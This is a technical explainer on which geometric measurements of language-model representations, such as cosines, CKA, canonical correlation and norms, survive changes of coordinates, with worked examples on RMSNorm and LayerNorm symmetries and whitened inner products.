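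All of these results concern the final hidden state. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends them to earlier layers. If two models have the same outputs and the layers after a given point change distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, the vectors at that point agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error that goes to zero as L does. Because rotations preserve angles, this seems to make angles approximately identifiable, but only under the assumption about distances. Stretching an earlier layer's coordinates and undoing the stretch in the next layer leaves the predictions unchanged but violates that assumption. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to test empirically.

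### Checking the conditions on real models

The diversity condition takes two singular value decompositions to check, and a comparison of two models takes a few further steps.

1. Subtract the mean unembedding vector from every unembedding vector and compute the singular values of the resulting matrix. The condition requires d of them to be clearly above rounding error.
2. Save final hidden states, after the last normalisation, for many more than d varied contexts. Compute their singular values without subtracting the mean, because the condition concerns their span from the origin. Again, d of them have to be clearly above rounding error.
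3. If either count falls short, use the singular vectors to build an orthonormal basis for each span. The rank of the matrix of dot products between the two bases is the effective complexity.
4. For two models, confirm that the vocabularies match, then measure the logit distance on the same contexts as well as the KL divergence.
5. Fit a matrix B that maps the first model's hidden states to the second's, and test it on contexts left out of the fit. B has d² entries and can fit any d independent hidden states perfectly, so the fit needs many more contexts than that.
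6. Fit a second matrix A between the centred unembedding vectors. For models with equal predictions, BᵀA is the identity.

The last step matters because a good linear fit alone doesn't show that two models make the same predictions. In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues show that two models can have perfect canonical correlations for both hidden states and unembedding vectors and still make different predictions. For the predictions to be equal, the two fitted maps also have to match each other.

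Nelson and colleagues ran the fit in step 5 on two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, trained from different random seeds. They measured the average error as a fraction of the diameter of the cloud of vectors. The best reordering of coordinates left an error of 0.219, the best rigid map 0.150 and the best linear map 0.131. The linear map therefore leaves 60 per cent of the error that reordering leaves, although they describe the linear alignment as excellent. Their measure is also a Euclidean distance, so stretching the second model's coordinates would change it without changing any prediction. Two alternatives avoid this problem: canonical correlation, and passing the mapped hidden states through the second model's unembedding matrix and comparing the resulting probabilities with that model's own.

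The theorems don't cover models with different vocabularies, but Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a version of their result holds for the tokens that two vocabularies share. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) provides some experimental evidence on such pairs. Linear maps with an added constant, fitted between the final hidden states of independently trained language models, preserved performance on classification and sometimes on text generation. Success depended on how compatible the tokenisers were and on the size of the source model, and transfer worked better from stronger models to weaker ones than the reverse. The effect appeared only in the last one or two layers, as the theorems would suggest.

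## Sorting measurements by whether they survive a change of coordinates

A model's predictions determine its final hidden states at best up to an invertible linear map. They therefore determine a measurement only if no such map changes it, which a researcher can usually check by hand. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) separates a claim about representations into an object, the procedure that produces it, and the statement made about it. This separation leads to a four-step check.

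1. Name the object. It may be a displacement, a readout, a subspace or a single number.
2. Write down how it transforms. A displacement δ becomes A⁻ᵀδ, a readout β becomes Aβ, and a subspace moves with the vectors in it.
3. Check that the procedure is equivariant, meaning that running it on the transformed hidden states gives the transformed object.
4. Check that the statement is invariant, meaning that it holds for the transformed object exactly when it holds for the original.

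The mean difference passes step 3, because averaging the transformed hidden states gives the same result as transforming their average. The statement "the directions for French and Spanish are parallel" then passes step 4, but "they are 80 degrees apart" fails it. The first principal component, the direction in which hidden states vary most, fails step 3. Suppose hidden states have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Tripling the second coordinate raises its variance to 9, so the first principal component moves from the first axis to the second, although the map leaves the first axis where it was.

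Claims that name individual coordinates fail under even simpler changes. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) describes a test that reorders a model's coordinates and flips some of their signs without affecting its behaviour. In four language models, none of the ten coordinate numbers listed by an attribution method stayed the same, while the logits moved by only about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Applying the same reordering to the original list gave all ten of the new numbers. The list is therefore equivariant under reordering rather than invariant, and a statement such as "coordinate 1,512 matters most" depends on how the coordinates are ordered.

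### Which measurements survive

The table largely follows Yao and colleagues' audit of common quantities. Each measurement is listed under the widest class of maps that preserves it. "Rotation" includes reflections.

| Measurement | Reason |
|---|---|
| **Survives any invertible linear map** | |
| Log-odds; logits, up to a constant shared by all tokens | A and its inverse cancel |
| Existence of a linear separator | The readout Aβ gives the same scores as before |
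| Parallelism of differences | If u = cv, the same c relates the transformed vectors |
| Rank; span and intersection of subspaces | They depend only on which vectors are sums of which others |
| Canonical correlation | Both versions offer the same set of linear readouts |
| **Survives only rotations and uniform scaling** | |
| Cosine, orthogonality, angles between subspaces | They need an inner product, but its overall scale cancels |
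| Principal components | They rank directions by variance |
| Participation ratio | It depends on ratios of variances |
| Linear CKA | It compares dot products between samples, after normalising |
| Nearest neighbours | They depend on the order of distances |
| **Survives only rotations** | |
| Norms and distances | They need a fixed scale |
| Reconstruction loss of a sparse autoencoder | It is a squared distance |

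The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a set of hidden states uses. It equals (Σvᵢ)²/Σvᵢ², where vᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. For two components with equal variance, the ratio is 2. Multiplying one coordinate by 3 multiplies its variance by 9 and lowers the ratio to 1.22, even though the hidden states still fill both dimensions.

Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares two models on the same texts. Let X and Y hold their hidden states, with one row per text and the mean of each column subtracted. As *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) defines it,

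CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Cain describes both CKA and canonical correlation as approximations to invariant quantities, but CKA can differ substantially between two versions of the same model. Take four hidden states at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and triple the second coordinate to get Y. Linear CKA between X and Y is 0.78, while both canonical correlations are 1.

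A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training minimises the squared length of the reconstruction error, plus a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero. After a change of coordinates, one can transform the autoencoder's weights to match, so that every coefficient stays the same on every text. But the error r becomes A⁻ᵀr, which usually has a different length. Even uniform scaling matters, because halving the hidden states divides the squared error by four and leaves the penalty on the coefficients unchanged. An autoencoder trained from scratch in the new coordinates can therefore learn a different dictionary.

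The measurements in the top group survive a change of coordinates only in their exact form. The differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.98, but stretching the second coordinate tenfold makes them orthogonal. Real hidden states almost always have full rank numerically, so researchers usually count the singular values above some threshold instead, and stretching can also move a singular value across that threshold. Claims that directions are "almost parallel" or that a representation is "effectively low-dimensional" therefore depend on the choice of inner product.

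### Analyses with several stages

Most analyses chain several procedures, and the result usually survives only the changes of coordinates that every procedure survives. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a researcher estimates a direction as a mean difference, compares it with other directions by cosine similarity, and uses its length to set a steering strength. Although any invertible map preserves the mean difference, only rotations preserve the whole analysis.

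SVCCA, a common variant of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), shows how preprocessing can remove an invariance. Roeder and colleagues explain that most of the variation in a learned representation tends to lie in a few dimensions, and that the many other, noisy dimensions can produce spuriously high correlations. SVCCA therefore keeps only the leading principal components of each model before computing the correlations. But a change of coordinates can alter which components it keeps. In the earlier example with variances of 4 and 1, SVCCA with one component keeps the first coordinate before the stretch and the second after it. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and the other model's only component tracks the first, the reported correlation drops from 1 to 0.

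Subtracting the mean from the unembedding vectors before comparing them removes the shift b, so only A can then change the cosines between them.

### Why a readout does not determine a displacement

Yao and colleagues also prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning readouts into displacements is compatible with every change of coordinates, except the rule that always returns zero. To see why in two dimensions, suppose a compatible rule f turns the readout β = (1, 0) into the displacement f(β) = (p, q). Any change of coordinates that leaves β unchanged must also leave f(β) unchanged.

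- Doubling the second coordinate of every readout leaves β unchanged and halves the second coordinate of every displacement. So q = q/2, which means that q = 0.
- The matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), from the three-token example, also leaves β unchanged, but moves the displacement (p, 0) to (p, −p). So p = 0.

In one dimension the result fails, because the rule f(β) = 1/β works.

With a fixed inner product, a conversion exists but survives fewer changes of coordinates. The Euclidean conversion, for example, takes the readout β itself as the displacement. Under a rotation Q combined with scaling by s, the readout becomes sQβ, while a displacement equal to β becomes Qβ/s. They still point the same way, but their lengths differ by a factor of s². A cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore survives rotations and uniform scaling, while adding the probe's weights to a hidden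 state at a fixed strength survives only rotations. In the three-token model, adding (1, −1) raised the log-odds of token 1 against token 2 by 2. If every readout doubles and every hidden state halves, the same procedure adds (2, −2) and raises the log-odds by 8.

The proposition covers only rules that use the readout alone. A rule that also uses data can remain consistent under every change of coordinates. For example, let Σ be the covariance of the hidden states over some set of texts. A change of coordinates turns Σ into A⁻ᵀΣA⁻¹, so Σβ becomes A⁻ᵀΣβ, which is how a displacement transforms. This is the conversion M⁻¹β with M = Σ⁻¹.

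The same covariance gives an invariant alternative to the cosine between two readouts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses βᵀΣβ′, the covariance of the two readouts' outputs across texts. Dividing it by the outputs' two standard deviations gives their correlation. If Σ is the identity in the three-token model, the readouts γ1 and γ2 have a cosine and a correlation of 0. After the change of coordinates with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), their cosine is 0.71 but their correlation is still 0. The correlation does depend on the choice of texts, and that paper used 114,688 positions in a web corpus.

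### Linear properties shared by all equivalent models

A property that is unchanged by every invertible linear map is guaranteed to be identifiable only if the diversity condition holds. Otherwise, two models with the same predictions can also differ nonlinearly in the dimensions that do not affect the output. Marconato and colleagues worked out which linear properties such models must still share.

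They start from a property called relational linearity. Let s be a context and q a query that follows it, such as "Is the text written in English?". The model is linear for q on a subspace Γ of readouts if some matrix T and vector t satisfy

γᵀλ(sq) = γᵀ(Tλ(s) + t)

for every context s and every readout γ in Γ. In other words, as far as the readouts in Γ are concerned, appending the query applies one fixed linear map and one fixed shift to the hidden state. Two more familiar properties follow.

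- **Linear probing.** A linear probe with a softmax, applied to λ(s), reproduces the model's probabilities for a set of answers to q. The weights for answer y are Tᵀγ(y) and the offset is tᵀγ(y). This requires the differences between the answers' unembedding vectors to lie in Γ.
- **Linear subspaces.** Let Γ_q be the set of all vectors Tᵀγ with γ in Γ, and suppose that it lies within the span of the unembedding differences. If the difference between two tokens' vectors lies in Γ_q, their log-odds after s equal a linear readout of λ(sq), up to a constant. In the paper's illustration, the log-odds of "English" against "other language" straight after a text track those of "yes" against "no" after the query.

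The probe here predicts what the model would answer, which may differ from the truth.

Theorem 14 of the paper concerns two models with the same next-token distribution. If the first is linear for q on Γ, Γ lies within its effective subspace 𝒩 for unembeddings, and Γ_q lies within its effective subspace ℳ for hidden states, then the second is linear for q on the corresponding subspace. Under these conditions, either all the equivalent models have this property or none do, and the same is true of the linear probing and linear subspaces that follow from it. If the diversity condition holds and the widths are equal, ℳ and 𝒩 fill the whole space, so both containment conditions hold automatically. The second model's map is then A⁻ᵀTAᵀ and its shift is A⁻ᵀt.

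Without these conditions, a probe can rely on dimensions that have no effect on the output. The width-3 model in the previous section had hidden states (1, 1, 0), (2, −1, 0) and (3, 0, 0). A linear probe with readout (−1, −2, 0) gives −3, 0 and −3, so it separates the second context from the other two, but only by using the second coordinate, which affects no logit. The width-1 model with hidden states 1, 2 and 3 makes the same predictions, but no linear probe can separate 2 from 1 and 3, because 2 lies between them.

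Parallelism has a similar limit. By Theorem 15, if two differences between unembedding vectors are parallel within 𝒩, the corresponding differences in every equivalent model are parallel within that model's own effective subspace. The full differences need not be parallel. In the width-3 model, tokens 1, 2 and 3 have unembedding vectors (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 0). The differences of tokens 2 and 3 from token 1 are 45 degrees apart, but their projections onto 𝒩, the first axis, are parallel. In the width-1 model, the corresponding differences are 1 and 2.

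Marconato and colleagues also express parallelism within 𝒩 in terms of predictions. Two pairs of tokens are parallel in this sense exactly when the log-odds of one pair are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the other in every context. In the example, the log-odds of token 3 against token 1 are always twice those of token 2 against token 1. One can therefore test for parallelism from output probabilities alone, without choosing an inner product. The requirement is strict for pairs such as "easy"/"easiest" and "lucky"/"luckiest", because a single context that favours one superlative but not the other violates it.

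### What full invariance costs

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a similarity measure invariant to all invertible linear maps can fail to detect any difference between models. Let X and Y be the representations of n samples in two networks of width d. If d is at least n and each set of n vectors is linearly independent, the measure gives X and Y the same similarity to any third representation Z. The proof extends each set of vectors to a basis of the whole space. Some invertible matrix maps one basis to the other and so turns X into Y, and applying that matrix doesn't change the measure.

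Whitening the hidden states first makes any rotation-invariant measure fully invariant, but this has the same problem. When there are no more samples than dimensions and the samples are linearly independent, whitening gives them all the same length and makes the angle between every pair the same, whatever the model.

Canonical correlations can be high by chance even when there are more samples than dimensions. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors of width d, the mean squared canonical correlation is about d/n. At a width of 4,096, that is 0.41 with 10,000 contexts, and bringing it below 0.05 takes about 82,000 contexts. Shuffling one model's contexts and repeating the calculation gives the chance level for a particular dataset. Chance can also inflate CKA, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a corrected version for which a value near zero means no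 more agreement than chance.

Kornblith and colleagues compared the measures on pairs of networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in the other was the one at the same position. They ran the test on convolutional image classifiers and on transformers that translate English into German, reading the transformers' vectors at several points in each layer.

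| Layers matched correctly (%) | CCA, mean correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1.4 | 99.3 |
| Transformers, after normalisation | 85.3 | 78.6 |
| Transformers, after the learned rescaling of each coordinate | 85.3 | 95.6 |
| Transformers, residual stream | 90.9 | 73.6 |

CCA works well on transformers, and in the residual stream it does better than linear CKA, although its failure on the convolutional networks helped make CKA popular. In the two middle rows, the learned rescaling, which multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, raises CKA's accuracy by 17 points but cannot affect CCA, which is invariant to such rescaling.

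Kornblith and colleagues argue that such differences of scale carry information. Networks trained from different starting weights have similar leading principal components, but a fully invariant measure scores two networks that share only their largest components the same as two that share only their smallest. In the transformers, CKA after the rescaling showed that attention blocks resemble other attention blocks more than they resemble feed-forward blocks. CCA did not show this pattern, which was consistent across networks.

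## Finding which changes of coordinates a real transformer allows

The theorems so far treat the network as an arbitrary function that produces hidden states. A transformer is more constrained. Its normalisation layers compute lengths, its residual additions force all layers to share one set of coordinates, and some models use the same matrix to look up tokens at the start and to score them at the end. A version of the model with different angles might therefore not be a transformer. The allowed changes of coordinates are those that new weights can produce without any new component. Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about the function a model computes must remain true under at least these changes. Which changes are allowed depends on the reading point, the place in the network where a researcher takes the vectors.

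| Reading point | Changes that new weights can produce | Do cosines survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state, separate input and output matrices | A rotation, then any rescaling of each coordinate | No |
| Final hidden state, one shared matrix | Reordering and sign flips of coordinates, uniform scaling | Yes |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | Rotations, uniform scaling | Yes |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | Rotations that respect the mean, any change to the mean | Only after subtracting the mean |
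| Queries and keys | Any invertible matrix per head, fewer with rotary position encoding | No |
| Values | Any invertible matrix per head | No |

The first two rows assume RMSNorm.

### Trading the final gain against the unembedding matrix

RMSNorm, the usual normalisation in recent open models, divides a residual vector x by the root mean square of its coordinates. The result, n(x), has length √d, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The learned factor that then multiplies coordinate i is called its gain, gᵢ, so the final hidden state has coordinates λᵢ = gᵢnᵢ(x). Now pick any nonzero numbers c₁, …, c_d. Divide each gain gᵢ by cᵢ, and multiply coordinate i of every unembedding vector by cᵢ:

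λ′ᵀγ′(y) = Σ (gᵢ/cᵢ)nᵢ(x) · cᵢγᵢ(y)
= Σ gᵢnᵢ(x)γᵢ(y) = λᵀγ(y).

This is a change of coordinates with a diagonal A, and it keeps the model's architecture the same. In the three-token model, c = (1, 3) moves γ3 from (−1, −1) to (−1, −3) and reduces its angle with γ1 from 135 to 108 degrees. The hidden state becomes (2, ⅓), and the logits are still 2, 1 and −3.

An RMSNorm gain scales each coordinate separately, so it cannot mix them. If the rest of the network is unchanged, a general A therefore requires adding one linear map, A⁻ᵀ, between the last RMSNorm and the unembedding matrix.

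Some models tie their embeddings, which means they use the same vector for a token in the input and in the unembedding. Rescaling the unembedding coordinates therefore rescales the input too. The first normalisation layer then divides each token's vector by a different length than before, and no gain can correct this, because the error varies from token to token. When the gains differ from one another, the only changes left are reordering the coordinates and flipping some of their signs, or multiplying everything in the residual stream by one constant and dividing the final gain by it. Neither changes a cosine, but storing a second copy of the matrix and rescaling only that copy gives an untied model with the same predictions and different angles.

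### Rotating the residual stream

In a network without normalisation, any invertible matrix S can transform the residual stream without changing the network's output. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) proves this by multiplying everything that layers write by S and everything they read by S⁻¹. RMSNorm rules out most of these matrices, because it divides each vector by a measure of its length, and S usually changes the ratios between lengths. A rotation U preserves every length, so applying it before or after the normalisation n gives the same result, n(Ux) = Un(x).

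To rotate a whole model, first fold each gain into the matrices that read the normalised vector, by multiplying it into their columns and setting the gain itself to 1. Then change all the weights together:

- each token's starting vector e becomes Ue, as does any position vector added to it;
- each matrix W that reads from the residual stream, to produce queries, keys, values or the input of a feed-forward block, becomes WUᵀ;
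- each matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes UW, and a bias b added there becomes Ub;
- each unembedding vector γ becomes Uγ.

*ARO* (Gong, Zazo et al., 2026) explains that every layer needs the same U because a residual addition only makes sense if the old vector and the update are in the same coordinates.

If the gains are left unchanged, the allowed changes of coordinates depend on whether the vectors after each gain must change in the same way as the residual stream. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* proves that if they must, only signed permutations, which reorder coordinates and flip signs, are allowed. The proof requires that no two coordinates have equal gains at every layer, which was true of all five public models inspected. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* lets the two change differently, and can therefore rotate the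 residual stream by an arbitrary U. It replaces each reading matrix W with W diag(g)Uᵀdiag(g)⁻¹, where diag(g) is the diagonal matrix of the gains just before it. The vectors after the gain then change by diag(g)U diag(g)⁻¹, which is generally not a rotation, so cosines between them can change even though cosines in the residual stream do not.

In an untied model, a rotation of the residual stream and a new final gain can together produce every inner product on the final hidden state. Let M be the matrix of the inner product one wants. Then diag(g)M diag(g) is symmetric and positive definite, so it equals UᵀS²U for some rotation U and some diagonal S with positive entries. Rotate the residual stream by U and use the diagonal of S as the new final gain. A displacement u of the old hidden state becomes SU diag(g)⁻¹u, and the ordinary dot product of two such displacements is

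(SU diag(g)⁻¹u)ᵀ(SU diag(g)⁻¹v) = uᵀMv.

This requires no added linear map. A general A differs from this construction only by a further rotation, which doesn't change any angles. In the three-token model with equal gains, we can rotate by 45 degrees, then multiply the second coordinate of each unembedding vector by 3 and divide the second gain by 3. This raises the cosine between γ1 and γ2 from 0 to 0.8. So two ordinary transformers with the same architecture and predictions can have very different angles at their final hidden states.

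LayerNorm, the older normalisation used in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing, so a permitted rotation must also map the all-ones vector to itself or its negative. With gains, the only permitted rotations are permutations, with or without a sign flip applied to every coordinate. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* reports that flipping signs independently in GPT-2 changed some logit by 105.8, while permitted changes to five RMSNorm models changed no logit by more than 1.28 × 10⁻⁴. Gong and colleagues found that rotating a LayerNorm transformer changed its predictions very little, but that model had about a million parameters and random weights. The coordinates of a random vector average close to zero, so subtracting their mean makes little difference. The GPT-2 result suggests that changes LayerNorm doesn't permit have larger effects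 in trained models.

LayerNorm also allows a change to the residual stream that RMSNorm does not. Every later LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so a layer can add the same number to all the coordinates it writes without affecting any prediction. This can change cosines. For example, the displacements (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) are orthogonal, but adding 3 to every coordinate gives (4, 2, 3) and (4, 4, 1), whose cosine is 0.87. For a LayerNorm model, one should therefore subtract each displacement's mean before computing a cosine in the residual stream.

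### Whether RMSNorm singles out the Euclidean norm

RMSNorm makes the Euclidean norm part of the network's computation, because the network divides by the length of the residual vector at every layer. One could argue that this settles the choice of inner product, since the Euclidean norms of all vectors determine an inner product.

At the final hidden state, the outputs offer some support for this. Because n(x) always has length √d, the hidden states satisfy

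Σ(λᵢ/gᵢ)² = d

in every context, apart from the small constant in the denominator. They lie on an ellipsoid, and the logits do too. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* uses this to recover the unembedding matrix, with the final gain folded in, up to a rotation instead of an arbitrary invertible matrix. If the hidden states are varied enough to determine the ellipsoid, they single out one inner product, whose matrix M has the entries 1/gᵢ² on its diagonal. A change of coordinates changes M, but it moves the ellipsoid in the same way, so angles measured with this inner product stay the same. To use it, divide each displacement of the final hidden state by the gains, coordinate by coordinate, and then take the ordinary cosine. For differences between unembedding vectors, multiply by the gains instead.

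Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) confirmed in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that real outputs lie on such ellipsoids. They took log-probabilities from models including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, undid each candidate model's last linear layer and gain, and measured how far the result was from a sphere. The model that produced the output always had the smallest distance, by several orders of magnitude. Someone who has the weights can read off the gains, but finding the ellipsoid from outputs alone is much harder. At a width of 4,096, it takes about 8.4 million logit vectors, and the fitting time grows with the sixth power of the width.

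Published cosines of final hidden states usually use a different inner product from this one. Suppose the gains are 1 and 2. The displacements (1, 1) and (1, −1) of λ are orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, but dividing by the gains gives (1, ½) and (1, −½), whose cosine is 0.6. RMSNorm computes the Euclidean length before it applies the gains, and nothing in the network computes the Euclidean length of λ.

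The network also makes limited use of the norm. Suppose a residual vector has length 10 and two layers each add an update of length 3 at right angles to it. The new length is 11.7 if the updates are parallel to each other and 10.9 if they are orthogonal. The angle between the updates therefore changes the divisor in the next normalization step by about 7 per cent, which rescales everything the next layer reads by the same factor. That layer's reading weights still determine whether it can distinguish the two updates.

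A network could make the same predictions without using this particular norm. For any invertible B, it could store Bx in the residual stream instead of x, and replace the Euclidean length in each normalisation layer with the length of B⁻¹ times the stored vector. It would then no longer use standard RMSNorm. The norm therefore supports claims about how this architecture processes its residual stream, but it does not rule out other inner products, such as those built from covariances.

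The outputs determine even less about earlier layers. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) built a toy model of width 64 and recovered its unembedding matrix almost exactly, up to a rotation. In a second toy model, the inputs to the preceding feed-forward block spanned only 8 of the 64 dimensions. Changing how the block's first matrix acts on the other 56 did not change any output, so the outputs could not determine 1,792 of the matrix's 2,048 parameters.

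### Comparing lengths across layers

Even with RMSNorm, lengths at different depths may not be comparable. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, shows that one can multiply the residual stream by a different positive number a(ℓ) at each layer ℓ without changing the function. If F is the update that a layer computes, the original network has h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(n(h(ℓ−1))). Multiplying both sides by a(ℓ) gives

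a(ℓ)h(ℓ) = (a(ℓ)/a(ℓ−1)) [a(ℓ−1)h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ−1)F(n(h(ℓ−1)))].

The term in square brackets is the rescaled input plus a rescaled update. F still receives the same input, because n removes the factor a(ℓ−1). The last normalisation removes the final factor, so the logits do not change.

The factor a(ℓ)/a(ℓ−1) multiplies the whole sum, including the old vector that the skip connection carries forward. A standard transformer has no weight on the skip connection, so, as Mazaheri notes, the rescaled network computes the same function with a slightly different architecture. New weights alone can only rescale all layers by the same number, which multiplies the starting vectors and everything the layers add to them.

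Mazaheri was concerned with the Jacobian lens, which reads intermediate layers by estimating how a small change at one layer affects the last. For each layer ℓ, the estimate is a matrix J, averaged over texts, which the rescaling multiplies by a(last)/a(ℓ). A researcher who compares the sizes of these matrices across layers may therefore be measuring an arbitrary factor. Mazaheri tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, setting a(ℓ) to 1 below layer 20 and to 2 from layer 20 on. As predicted, the average diagonal entry of J doubled at layer 19 and stayed the same at layer 20, while no logit changed by more than 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

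The check needs 32-bit precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format often used to run language models, rounding errors accumulated to a drift of about 3 per cent, enough to hide whether the function had stayed the same. In 32-bit precision, Mazaheri's main measure, a concept's rank in the vocabulary after the final normalisation, changed by at most 4 × 10⁻⁶. The rescaling also leaves cosines between two vectors at the same layer unchanged. However, a learned translator that adds a constant to the intermediate vector has to be refitted, because the constant stays the same size while the vector grows.

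### Queries, keys and values

Each head in an attention block computes a query q for the current position and a key k for every position it can attend to. The dot products qᵀk determine how much the head takes from each position. In the basic design, no normalisation or residual addition acts on q and k, so any invertible matrix Λ can transform them. If ΛW_Q replaces the query matrix W_Q, and Λ⁻ᵀW_K replaces the key matrix W_K, every qᵀk stays the same, just as every logit did under the paired map of hidden states and unembedding vectors. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) lists only rotations for queries and keys, because it applies the same matrix to both.

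Each head also computes a value for every position, takes a weighted sum of the values and passes it through an output matrix. Multiplying the values by an invertible matrix and the output matrix by its inverse also leaves the head's output unchanged. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, so they also have to share the invertible matrices applied to them. Feed-forward blocks allow a narrower range of changes. For the gated blocks in Llama-style models, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives a rescaling that multiplies one branch of a hidden unit by a constant and divides the unit's output weights by the same constant.

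Many models also use rotary position encoding, which splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Yao and colleagues show that Λ must then commute with all these rotations. If the pairs rotate at different speeds, Λ can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. For a head of width 128, this reduces Λ's free parameters from 16,384 to 128.

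The remaining freedom is enough to change cosines. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are orthogonal, and their dot products with the query (1, 0, 2, 0) are 3 and −1. Multiplying the first pair of coordinates by 3 in the keys and dividing it by 3 in the query leaves both dot products unchanged but raises the cosine between the keys from 0 to 0.8.

This affects a practical method. KeyDiff saves memory on long texts by using the cosines between a head's keys to decide which tokens to discard. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can therefore lead it to discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works well in tests, but they object to explaining its success by the geometry of the keys. They propose measuring the distance between two keys by

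d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂),

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries that the head actually computes. This is the mean squared change in qᵀk when one key replaces the other. In the example, if the head only ever computes that one query, the squared distance is 16 both before and after the rescaling.

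## Choosing an inner product by whitening the unembedding vectors

The best-known proposal for an inner product on the final hidden state computes it from the unembedding vectors, much as Yao and colleagues' distance between keys uses an inner product computed from the queries that multiply those keys. In their 2023 paper, Park and colleagues arrived at it by requiring that concepts be orthogonal if they can vary independently.

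### Orthogonality for concepts that vary freely

A concept in this framework is a factor with two values, such as male or female, that one can change in the output without changing anything else. Pairs of tokens that differ only in that factor, such as "king" and "queen", define the concept. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. For example, gender is separable from the choice between English and French, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The choice between English and French is not separable from the choice between English and Russian, because no word can be French and Russian at once.

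Let γ_W be the direction of concept W among differences of unembedding vectors. An inner product uᵀMv on these differences is a causal inner product if γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z.

This property matters for steering because M converts the readout γ_W into a steering vector, Mγ_W. Adding Mγ_W to a hidden state changes the log-odds between two tokens that differ only in Z by a multiple of (Mγ_W)ᵀγ_Z. Under a causal inner product this quantity is zero, so a steering vector built from the readout for gender changes gender without changing language.

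Finding M directly would require reliable directions for a huge number of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that if a token with unembedding vector γ is drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, its scores (Mγ_W)ᵀγ and (Mγ_Z)ᵀγ are uncorrelated for any separable concepts W and Z. For instance, learning that a random word is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man.

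Now take d concepts that are all separable from one another and whose directions form a basis. Scale each direction to length 1 under M, and make the directions the columns of a matrix G. Theorem 3.4 states that

M⁻¹ = GGᵀ and GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary and D is some diagonal matrix with positive entries. The proof is short.

1. The directions are orthogonal and have length 1, so GᵀMG = I. Rearranging gives M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
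2. The scores are uncorrelated, so their covariance matrix GᵀM Cov(γ) MG is diagonal. Call it D⁻¹.
3. By step 1, MG = G⁻ᵀ. Step 2 then becomes G⁻¹Cov(γ)G⁻ᵀ = D⁻¹, and inverting both sides gives the second equation.

### The diagonal matrix that the theorem leaves open

M has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and orthogonality among d concepts imposes d(d − 1)/2 constraints. The remaining d degrees of freedom are the entries of D. Each entry is one divided by the variance of a concept's score across the vocabulary, so choosing D means choosing these variances.

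Park and colleagues set D = I, which gives every concept the same variance and makes M = Cov(γ)⁻¹. They state that they have no principle for choosing a unique D. Setting D = I is practical because it removes G from the formula, so M can be computed without first finding d separable concepts.

The choice of D affects the cosine similarity between vectors. Suppose that Cov(γ) = I in two dimensions, with gender along the first axis and language along the second. If D = I, then M = I, but if D has diagonal entries 1 and 9, M has diagonal entries 1 and 1/9. Gender and language are orthogonal in both cases, but the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, −1), which each mix the two concepts, is 0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

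The theorem also does not rule out any inner product on its own. For every symmetric positive definite M, some basis G satisfies both equations, because a single basis can always diagonalise two such matrices. Ruling out an inner product therefore requires knowing the directions of actual concepts. For example, the Euclidean inner product satisfies both equations if the concepts lie along the principal axes of the unembedding vectors.

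### Computing whitened cosines

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, write out the covariance calculation in steps 1 and 2.

1. Take the unembedding matrix, with one row per token and n rows in all. Subtract the mean row from every row, and call the result C.
2. Compute Σ = CᵀC/n in 64-bit precision. This is Cov(γ).
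3. Compute the eigenvalues of Σ. If some are zero up to rounding error, work only within the span of the other eigenvectors.
4. Estimate each concept's direction as the average difference over its token pairs.
5. For two directions u and v, the cosine is uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u · vᵀΣ⁻¹v). For two displacements of hidden states, use Σ instead of Σ⁻¹.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with tokens assigned to the concepts at random.

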